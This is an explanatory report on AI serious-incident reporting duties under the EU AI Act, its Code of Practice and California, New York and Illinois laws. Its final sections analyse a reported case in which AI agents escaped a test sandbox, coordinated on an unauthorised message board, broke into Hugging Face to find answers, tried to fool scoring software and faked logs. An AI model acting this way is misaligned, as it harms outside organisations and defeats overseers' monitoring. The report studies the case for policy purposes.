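# Serious Incident Reporting for AI: Definitions, Thresholds and Voluntary Codes

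## What incident reporting is for and which rules require it

Serious incident reporting means that the developer of an AI system tells a public authority when the system has been involved in serious harm, or has behaved in a way that makes serious harm more likely. Airlines and makers of medical devices have long had to file similar reports, but the duty is new for AI developers. The European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, contains two reporting duties, and a voluntary code from 2025 sets out how companies can meet one of them. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois each have a law that requires the makers of the largest AI models to report certain events to the state.

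### Why an authority wants reports

A company that builds an AI model can read its own logs, test results and internal messages, while a government mostly sees what the company chooses to publish. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) base the case for mandatory reporting on this information gap. They add that companies may be reluctant to disclose the events that governments would need to know about to close it.

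The events of July 2026 illustrate the gap. On 16 July Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible, running on two of its models during an internal test of hacking ability. Even then, as Arnold and Llerena point out, outsiders could not tell how hard the test environment had been to escape, how long the break-in had gone unnoticed, or whether earlier incidents should have warned the company. They needed those details to judge how alarming the event was, and OpenAI was best placed to supply them.

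The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives four aims for reporting: to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust. These aims depend largely on what happens after a report arrives, and the AI Act sets out some of the steps for high-risk systems. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, which reproduces the legal text, the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. The company must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry into the causes. National authorities must pass every serious incident to the Commission at once, whether or not they have acted on it, so that someone can notice if the same failure occurs in several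 countries.

Over the longer term, incident reports also help investigators find common causes of failures and prevent repeats. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that real use produces failures that pre-release testing misses, through unexpected behaviour, deliberate attacks or unplanned uses. Finding common causes requires comparable reports, but Sidhu and colleagues found that existing schemes define, classify and record incidents so differently that their lessons are hard to combine.

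Writing an incident report takes staff away from containing the problem, and a badly designed reporting duty can discourage companies from looking for risks. If a company has to report only what its own risk assessments find, it has a reason to assess less. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a brief notice first and a full report later, along with minimum standards for the assessments. They also warn that reporting to an agency with little authority or expertise creates the same burden with almost none of the benefit. A purely voluntary system puts companies that report at a disadvantage, because they attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

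### Logs, reports and public disclosure

A company can record an incident in an internal log, report it confidentially to an authority, and disclose it in a public statement. These actions are easy to confuse, and a company can take one without the others.

The log is the company's own record of what its systems did and what went wrong. Everything else draws on it, and it contains only what people or automated monitors noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A company that relies only on automatic alerts will have an incomplete log.

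A report to an authority contains only part of that record, and the officials who receive it must keep it confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act covers confidentiality and also lets the Commission and member states share information with non-EU governments that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy makes it less risky for a company to be candid, but it also means that outsiders may be unable to see that a reporting system is working, which conflicts somewhat with the aim of building public trust.

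Public disclosure reaches everyone, including other companies that may be running the same vulnerable software. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor rely on press coverage, and the database also takes submissions from the public, so they are a poor guide to what companies know privately. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI published an account and, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), also disclosed the events to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models.

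### The six parts of a reporting duty

Every reporting duty must specify six things: who reports, what event triggers the report, what starts the deadline, what the report contains, who receives it, and what happens if no one reports. A gap in any one can make the duty ineffective.

The AI Act places the duty to report on the provider, the company that develops an AI model or system and supplies it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital or an employer, is a deployer. The deployer often sees the harm first, so under Article 73 the deadline runs, where applicable, from when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The American state laws use the term "frontier developers" for the makers of the largest models.

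Most of the argument is about which events must be reported. Lawyers and policy researchers call the conditions an event must meet the reporting threshold. The AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", one that directly or indirectly leads to one of four listed kinds of harm. The state laws use "critical safety incident", which mostly requires actual harm but also covers one type of deceptive behaviour by a model. The deception condition is a pre-harm trigger, meaning that it requires a report before anyone has confirmed damage. A near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but did not, usually falls below the threshold. Article 73 of the AI Act also narrows the duty for makers of medical devices and for some providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, who must report only breaches of the rules that protect fundamental rights.

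A reporting deadline of hours or days has little effect unless the law defines when it starts. It usually starts at awareness, when the law considers the company to know of the incident. A stricter rule also counts constructive knowledge, meaning whatever the company would have found had it looked with reasonable care. Qualifiers such as "to the best of their knowledge" make a rule more lenient by limiting the company's obligations.

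Arnold and Llerena say the state laws require reports to contain little more than the date of the event and a brief summary, which would have answered hardly any of the open questions about Hugging Face. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report and complete it later. The recipient matters because an emergency-management office, a financial regulator and a specialist AI body have very different expertise. In the EU, the consequences of not reporting are less uniform than the headline fines suggest, as discussed below.

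### The rules and their status in December 2026

| Instrument | Who reports | Recipient | Legal force | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Binding | Formally 2 August 2026; in effect 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Binding | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
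| Code of Practice | Providers that sign its safety chapter | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Voluntary | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Binding | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Binding | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | State agency | Binding | Existing law by July 2026 |

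Two dates are in circulation for the first row, and both have a basis. "High-risk" is the legal category for AI in listed sensitive areas or in the safety components of regulated products. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives as examples software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates credit, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Providers of these systems were to start reporting on 2 August 2026. But on 8 July, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which delayed much of the high-risk regime because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

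The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act but did not change the date of Article 73, which is in a different chapter. Section 1 contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until then, the reporting duty is formally in force but applies to no system. Latvia's central bank tells companies on bank.lv that incident reporting starts on the two later dates, which is correct as practical advice.

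The gap will continue after 2027. Under the amended transition rule, a high-risk system already on the market when the classification rules take effect comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before then is enough to exempt the whole model line. A CV-sorting program first sold in November 2027 and never redesigned would stay outside Article 73 however many employers bought it afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

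The EU's Omnibus also changes where some reports go. When the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the provider will report to the AI Office, which then informs the national authority. Exceptions include systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The same route applies to AI built into EU-designated very large online platforms and search engines. This puts most reports from the biggest AI companies in one place, which should make patterns easier to spot.

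Guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. It does not appear to have published a final version, and Latvia's central bank still lists the guidance as a draft. The delay does little harm for now because the duty does not apply until December 2027, but companies will want settled definitions well before then.

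That leaves Article 55(1)(c) as the EU reporting duty that companies can breach today. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (the legal category for the most capable general models) to track, document and report, without undue delay, relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. It has applied since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before that date comply.

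The Code of Practice adds detail to this short provision. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to meeting reporting deadlines that vary with the severity of the incident, providing regular updates, and keeping the records for at least five years. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still satisfy Article 55 and show by other means that it does. Signing also does not by itself establish that a company complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research-service briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that only harmonised standards (official technical standards published in the EU's Official Journal) give a presumption of conformity. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

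In the United States, the three state laws share one definition of a critical safety incident but differ in when they take effect, how quickly incidents must be reported and who receives the reports. California's law took effect at the start of 2026, so it was in force in the month of the Hugging Face intrusion. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn from companies' assessments of models used internally. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing because the federal government is usually better equipped to act on threats to national security.

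### Fines and enforcement in the EU

For general-purpose models, Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could not impose fines, demand information or require access to a model until 2 August 2026, a year after the duty took effect. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and the national authorities began enforcing the Act on that date. The Hugging Face intrusion happened in the last weeks before enforcement began, when the duty already applied.

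Penalties for high-risk systems are less uniform. Article 99(4) sets the same maximum of 3% or €15 million, but only for breaches of listed obligations, and Article 73 is not on the list. A national authority could still fine a provider that has no procedure for reporting incidents, since the required quality management system must include one. For a single missed report, the authority has to rely on its own country's penalties. For systems under the AI Office, the European Union made a breach of any applicable provision subject to the fine, whether or not it is listed. The Office can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses an inspection or ignores a binding request for information. Two providers of similar hiring software could therefore face different consequences for the same failure to report, depending on whether one of them also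 built the underlying model.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a November report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents: how many there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. If the Commission still had to ask for the number, the companies had probably not given it a full count.

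## What the EU counts as a serious incident

How many serious incidents a company has had depends on what counts as one. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an AI system's incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- (a) a person dies or suffers serious harm to their health
- (b) the management or operation of critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption
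- (c) someone infringes an obligation under EU law that exists to protect fundamental rights
- (d) property or the environment suffers serious harm

The list is closed, so an event that leads to none of these outcomes is not a serious incident, however alarming. But according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), many of the terms are vague or undefined in the Act, and companies have widely criticised the confusion this causes when they try to build reporting procedures. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic article from shortly before the Act became law, had already raised the problem of how to judge seriousness consistently.

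The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, fills many of the gaps, but only for high-risk systems. The Commission interprets the definition for general-purpose models in separate guidelines, which differ on one important point.

### How a malfunction leads to harm

The Act does not define "incident", but the Commission treats it as an unplanned deviation in performance. It treats a malfunction as any failure to work as intended or to perform as well as the provider's technical documentation states. Its examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. AI systems do these things routinely, so whether an event counts as a serious incident depends almost entirely on the harm it leads to.

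Under the draft, a malfunction causes harm if, without it, the harm would not have happened in the same form, or probably would not have. Lawyers call this a but-for test. "Indirectly" means that other people's decisions can come between the malfunction and the harm. In the Commission's examples, a doctor relies on a wrong analysis of a scan and harms the patient, a lender refuses a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged the applicant, and an employer considers only the candidates who passed a biased automated check.

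On its own, this test would make providers responsible for almost anything customers did with their products, so the Commission adds a limit. The customer must have used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and the incident must not come from unexpected use or unexpected errors by users. Article 3(49) contains no such limit. The limit makes sense when an employer feeds medical records into a CV-sorting program, but other cases are harder. For example, a provider could call it a user error when someone relies too heavily on software, but people predictably do this, and the Commission's own example of the scan depends on a doctor trusting the software too much.

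### What each kind of harm includes

For **health**, the Commission draws on EU guidance on medical devices. Serious harm to one person is enough, and it includes life-threatening illness or injury, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, and a new or longer stay in hospital. It also includes needing treatment to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment, so a patient who needs an unplanned operation because of an AI error has suffered serious harm even if they recover fully. Psychological disease counts if it keeps someone from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning.

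**Critical infrastructure** means anything necessary for an essential service, a definition the Act takes from the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. A disruption can be serious because it threatens lives, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activity. Those conditions are fairly easy to meet, but the disruption must also be irreversible, which is harder. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include damage that requires physical rebuilding, contaminated water or soil, patient data or financial records that no one can restore, a power substation that would take years to replace, and the loss of a satellite.

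Even then, the provider may not have to report, because Article 73 has an exemption for providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. The Commission notes that the resilience directive and NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, already require reports from operators in digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. It concludes that for AI systems in those sectors, only rights violations need reporting under the AI Act. But those directives place the duties on whoever runs the service, while the exemption is for providers. A software company that sells a grid-balancing system to an electricity operator may have no equivalent duty, yet under the draft it would have to report only rights violations.

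**Fundamental rights** are the only category in which the Act does not require seriousness. Read literally, one unlawful rejection of one job applicant would be a serious incident. The Commission rejects that reading because authorities would receive a stream of reports that needed no action. It wants reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", referring to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Its examples include:

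- a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender
- a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region
- an electricity system that uses a proxy for household income to decide whose power to cut
- an insurance tool that infers genetic conditions from pharmacy purchases and raises premiums

The Commission argues that everything on the list should be serious because the Act requires reports of "serious incidents". This has some merit, but the legislators wrote "serious" into the other three categories and left it out of this one, and a court could well treat the omission as deliberate. The phrase "on a large scale" is even harder to derive from the text, and it would exclude a single wrongful refusal of asylum, which can ruin a life.

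For **property**, the Commission considers whether damage leaves a thing unusable for its intended purpose, and says the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. Taken alone, the 5% test would count a delivery robot wrecking a €300 bicycle as serious harm, but not a fault that does €1 million of damage to a €50 million office building, a 2% loss. Other factors in the draft soften this, such as cultural significance, effects on livelihoods and knock-on damage. A footnote also makes monetary value and the scale of the harm relevant to seriousness in general.

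For harm to the **environment**, the Commission mostly refers to existing EU law, which considers the original condition of the place and how long-lasting, extensive and reversible the damage is. Reversible environmental damage can still qualify, whereas a reversible disruption of infrastructure never does.

### How the OECD's definitions differ

The Commission says it wants to align its reporting system wherever possible with that of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD uses three terms where the AI Act uses one. As the Commission quotes them, an *AI incident* is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, human rights and certain legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A *serious AI incident* is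 one in which the harm is more severe, such as death or irreversible disruption. An *AI hazard* is an event that is only potentially harmful.

The following table applies both sets of definitions to some invented events.

| Event | OECD term | Serious incident under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A warehouse robot bruises a worker | Incident | No |
| An AI fault cuts a city's power for ten hours, with full recovery | Incident | No |
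| A wrong scan analysis puts a patient in hospital | Serious incident | Yes |
| A hiring system unlawfully rejects one applicant because of ethnicity | Incident, possibly serious | Yes on the Act's wording, no on the Commission's reading |
| An AI system badly damages relations within a community, with no injury, property damage or breach of law | Serious incident | No |
| A tester finds and fixes a fault that could have killed a patient | Hazard | No |

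The OECD's definitions differ from the AI Act's mostly because their terms are broader. The OECD counts minor harm as an incident and includes harm to communities, which the Act leaves out. It also lists labour and intellectual property rights, but the difference here is smaller because the EU Charter protects some of these rights too. The Act's wording on fundamental rights is broader than the OECD's definition of a serious incident, which requires a serious violation. The Commission reads the Act's wording narrowly, which brings the two closer.

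The OECD also explicitly covers harm from *developing* an AI system, while Article 3(49) refers only to incidents and malfunctions of the system. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The cases raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

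### Three hard cases

Suppose an AI system marks a scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and a tumour goes untreated for a year. The patient has suffered serious harm, and the radiologist's decision does not break the causal chain. But under the but-for test, the system's error caused the harm only if the radiologist would have found the tumour without the software. In a similar example, the Commission avoids this problem by stipulating that the doctor would otherwise have spotted the condition easily. In real cases this is rarely known, although a provider could estimate its likelihood from how often radiologists miss such tumours unaided.

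The Commission's main example of indirect harm involves software that diagnoses disease from scans. Even if such a case meets the definition, the provider will probably not report it under Article 73, because this software is usually a medical device in EU law. The narrower duty for medical devices then applies, and harm to the patient is reported through the separate system for devices.

A hiring system that rejects applicants from one ethnic group is a more straightforward case. It closely matches the Commission's examples, and it makes no difference that the employer takes the final decision. But the Commission does not say how many applicants or employers must be affected, so a provider whose system rejected twelve people at one small company could argue that this was or was not a serious incident. If the same system harmed people across several member states, the case might also be a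 "widespread infringement", which shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to two.

The ten-hour power cut in the table is serious, but it fails the infrastructure test because the power came back. It could still qualify if someone who depended on a ventilator at home died, since the outage would have led indirectly to a death. Whether the provider has a serious incident can therefore depend on consequences it may learn of much later, or never. The Commission does address uncertainty about whether a disruption is irreversible. If this is still unknown at the two-day deadline, the provider should send an initial report, but this does not apply to a provider that restores service within hours.

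Even if the "irreversible" condition excludes the power cut from AI incident reporting, authorities would probably still hear about it, because NIS2 requires operators to report incidents that have caused or could cause severe disruption. Operators must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. But the report goes to a cybersecurity authority, which may not be the one that needs to know that an AI system failed.

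### Can a provider tell that someone's rights have been violated?

The objection to counting infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents is that providers don't have the data to identify them. A provider can learn of a death from a phone call, but deciding whether someone has infringed such a law takes legal judgment. The maker of a hiring system may see CVs and scores, but it usually does not see the applicants' ethnicity or whom the employer hired. Even a difference in rejection rates does not prove a breach, because EU law permits some practices that disadvantage a group if they are a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. The Commission's requirement of large scale adds to the difficulty, since judging it may take information from many customers. If companies cannot observe the event that triggers a duty to report, they will either report nothing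 or report every statistical difference to protect themselves.

A provider can report the facts, in an incomplete first report if necessary, without deciding whether they amount to a breach of fundamental-rights law. Under the draft, the market surveillance authority that receives such a report must inform the public bodies that enforce that law, and they are better placed to judge whether a breach occurred.

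Providers can establish some of the facts by examining their own systems. The maker of a hiring system can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores, which requires no data about real applicants. A biometrics company can measure error rates for different ethnic groups on a test set. In one of the Commission's examples, a lending model uses postcodes and systematically rejects people from mostly minority neighbourhoods. The provider can discover this by checking the model's inputs. Deployers that identify a serious incident must also inform the provider immediately, which the Commission takes to mean within 24 hours.

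This reply works well for crude discrimination that the system produces by itself, but less well when the problem comes from how a customer uses the system, such as when an employer sets a cut-off score that happens to exclude most of one group. The provider's tests may show no problem, and the employer has to notice it before it can tell the provider. The draft also accepts a likely causal link between the system and the harm, but does not say whether a likely infringement is enough. If providers have to be sure that someone broke the law, the objection largely succeeds. Guidance that specified which test results require a report would answer most of the objection.

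### Does the Code of Practice add cybersecurity breaches?

The Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not list. Besides setting deadlines for the four kinds of harm, the Code gives signatories five days to report such a breach, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. These breaches include cyberattacks and weight exfiltration, the unauthorized copying of a model's parameters out of secure storage. Either the Code has widened the definition of a serious incident, or the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that lead to one of the four harms.

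The Code's glossary supports the narrower reading. Where the safety chapter uses a term defined in Article 3 of the Act, as it does with "serious incident", the glossary gives the Act's definition precedence over any other interpretation. On this reading, a report on a breach that harmed someone's health would be due in five days instead of 15, and a breach that caused none of the listed harms would not have to be reported.

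On this reading, weight exfiltration would almost never count as a serious incident, because copying a model's weights does not itself kill anyone or disrupt infrastructure. It also would not count as serious harm to property under the Commission's test for high-risk systems, since the original still works. If someone stole one of the world's most capable models, the provider would have nothing to report until the thief used it to do damage. Yet the Code explicitly names weight exfiltration and sets a deadline for reporting it, which would be strange if the definition excluded almost every case.

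The glossary argument also has a weakness, because Article 3(49) defines serious incidents of AI *systems*, while the duty in Article 55 falls on providers of general-purpose AI *models*. The European Commission acknowledges this mismatch in its draft guidance. It had already addressed the mismatch in July 2025, the month the Code came out, in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines give the AI Office's view that the Article 55 duty covers the same four harms as for systems, plus serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, including exfiltration and cyberattacks.

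The Code sets a deadline for reporting events that, in the AI Office's view, the Act already requires providers to report. It does not itself widen the definition of a serious incident. If the reporting duty has widened, that is due to the AI Office's reading of the Act.

The AI Office's view that a breach is a "serious incident", the term Article 55 uses, is less certain. It reasons that breaches may affect two other duties in Article 55, to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to protect the model against attack. That explains why a report would be useful, but not why a breach meets the definition. A provider facing a fine could argue that Article 3(49) is the only definition in the Act and that its list is closed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively,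 but that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Until the Court rules, a provider that does not report stolen weights is taking a considerable risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. The Commission has also made the Code's approach more or less standard. Its official template from November 2025 follows the Code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

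The guidelines and the Code also differ on whose security they cover. The guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which most naturally describes an attack on the provider. The Code covers breaches resulting from the involvement of a signatory's model, so it also covers a model's attack on someone else, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. Herbosch considers the intrusion reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

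Two incidents involving OpenAI have since shown how unsettled the threshold is. In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had filed no formal report about the "RubyGems" security incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The article noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. That same month, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) found the takeover difficult to fit into Article 3(49) because no one died, no critical infrastructure failed, and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental-rights law. The Commission did not say which provision OpenAI had filed the report under.

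## The US state threshold and the Hugging Face intrusion

California's SB 53 also limits reporting to four kinds of event, but they differ from the four in the AI Act, and the bar is far higher for damage that injures no one. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" involving its models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Press accounts disagree about what the term covers, so it is best to start with the statute. In the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, a critical safety incident is any of these:

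1. someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
3. loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
4. a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

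A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.

The San Francisco broadcaster KQED left out the deception category in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which describes incidents as reportable only if they kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes all reportable incidents as happening outside an evaluation, but that condition applies only to deception. If a developer lost control of a model during a safety test and the model injured someone, the developer would have to report it.

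SB 53 adds to the confusion by defining the term twice. The second definition, in the chapter that protects whistleblowers, expands the first category to include weight theft that leads to property damage or loss. It helps determine which employees the law protects but does not widen the duty to report. So a developer need not report a theft of weights under the first category if no one is injured, however much the theft costs.

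### Catastrophic risk and the penalties

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. In that disaster, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
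- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

Risks from information that is already public or from lawful activity by the federal government don't count. A fall in a company's share price is not property damage.

These definitions cover injuries much more broadly than financial losses. If a developer loses control of an agent and the agent breaks a warehouse worker's wrist, that is a critical safety incident, because "bodily injury" need not be serious. If the agent instead destroys $900 million worth of bank records, the developer has nothing to report unless the agent also deceived the developer.

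A large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report, depending on the violation's seriousness. Only the attorney general can bring the case. The same cap applies to misleading statements about catastrophic risk and to breaches of the developer's own published safety framework. Smaller frontier developers also have to report but are not named in the penalty clause. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover.

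### How closely New York and Illinois match

Arnold and Llerena found that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, New York's original RAISE Act differed markedly from SB 53 in its definitions, duties and penalties until an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned them.

The remaining differences mostly concern procedure. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* calls them modest and notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report, while California gives them 15 days. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), it is the only US law that requires AI companies to have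 an independent third party audit their safety practices. An auditor might notice an incident that a company had failed to report, but audits don't change which incidents companies must report.

The consultancy KPMG (2026) suggests that the state laws could become a de facto national standard without a federal one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus on frontier AI, and mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Shared definitions make compliance easier, but they also carry any gap in California's definition into other states' laws. Officials in New York and Illinois could still interpret the same words more broadly than California's officials have.

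### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The agents got around the controls that were meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main culprit was an internal research model that the company never intended to release, although agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The same account gives most of these dates:

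| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a first message for other agents on an internal OpenAI system |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage, and later resumes its tests |
| 10 July | Agents obtain access to Hugging Face accounts |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers and extend their access |
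| 13–19 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's own research systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |

About 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board where they could share discoveries, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, Mission Local reported. The intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the court filing described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

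The known damage was small for an attack on this scale. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI (2026) said in a July update that its models had also used four accounts on four other online services as part of the incident. It reported no effect on its own customers' data.

The agents did not improve their test scores. Most already had the right answers through cheating, but they believed that the scoring software also checked how they had found them, which OpenAI's version did not.

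Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three categories. The third, loss of control, closely fits the event apart from the lack of injury. Whether OpenAI had to report therefore depends on whether the event met every part of the definition of the deception category.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, there was little public evidence on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. They thought the agents might have done so by evading its restrictions and using stolen information to complete its test. But the agents might also have simply used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

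The evidence for deception is now stronger. OpenAI gave two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their finding that the agents spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting their cheats, sometimes by tampering with logs. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

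But SB 53 only covers deception that a model uses to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. Scoring software measures performance, so tricking it is cheating on a test, which isn't obviously the same as escaping control. The agents also got onto the internet mainly by exploiting software flaws, which need not involve deception. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) mentions decoy activity meant to obscure what the agents were doing, but this comes from Hugging Face's account of the attack on its own systems, and the statute requires deception of the developer.

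The faked logs are the best evidence that this part of the definition was met. Engineers rely on logs to see what an agent has done, so a false entry can defeat monitoring even if the agent was only trying to get a better score. OpenAI could reply that the statute requires misleading the monitors to be the purpose, and that here it was a side effect. An AI agent's purpose is hard to determine, although OpenAI has published some of the agents' written reasoning. In one passage, an agent described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against its goal. That suggests it knew it might be breaking the rules, but not that it meant to hide this from OpenAI.

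### Does the exclusion for evaluations apply?

SB 53's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". Arnold and Llerena conclude that the intrusion arguably falls outside the exclusion because, as far as they know, nobody designed the test with an attack on a real company in mind.

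KQED's article also describes an earlier test that better illustrates what the exclusion is for. A researcher challenged a version of Anthropic's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back, and it succeeded. If a model deceives its developer during such a test, the developer has learned what it set out to learn, and there is little reason to treat the result as an emergency.

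OpenAI could argue that its evaluation elicited what it was designed to elicit. It prompted the models to attempt advanced exploitation through complex attack paths, with their usual safeguards off, and getting around security controls is a large part of hacking. But this argument would extend the exclusion to almost any misconduct during a hacking test. It also wouldn't cover the events in May, when agents were already exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission during training.

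### Did the intrusion demonstrate greater catastrophic risk?

Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. Better hacking ability makes a model's actions more consequential, but so do most improvements in AI. The intrusion caused little financial harm and no injuries, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

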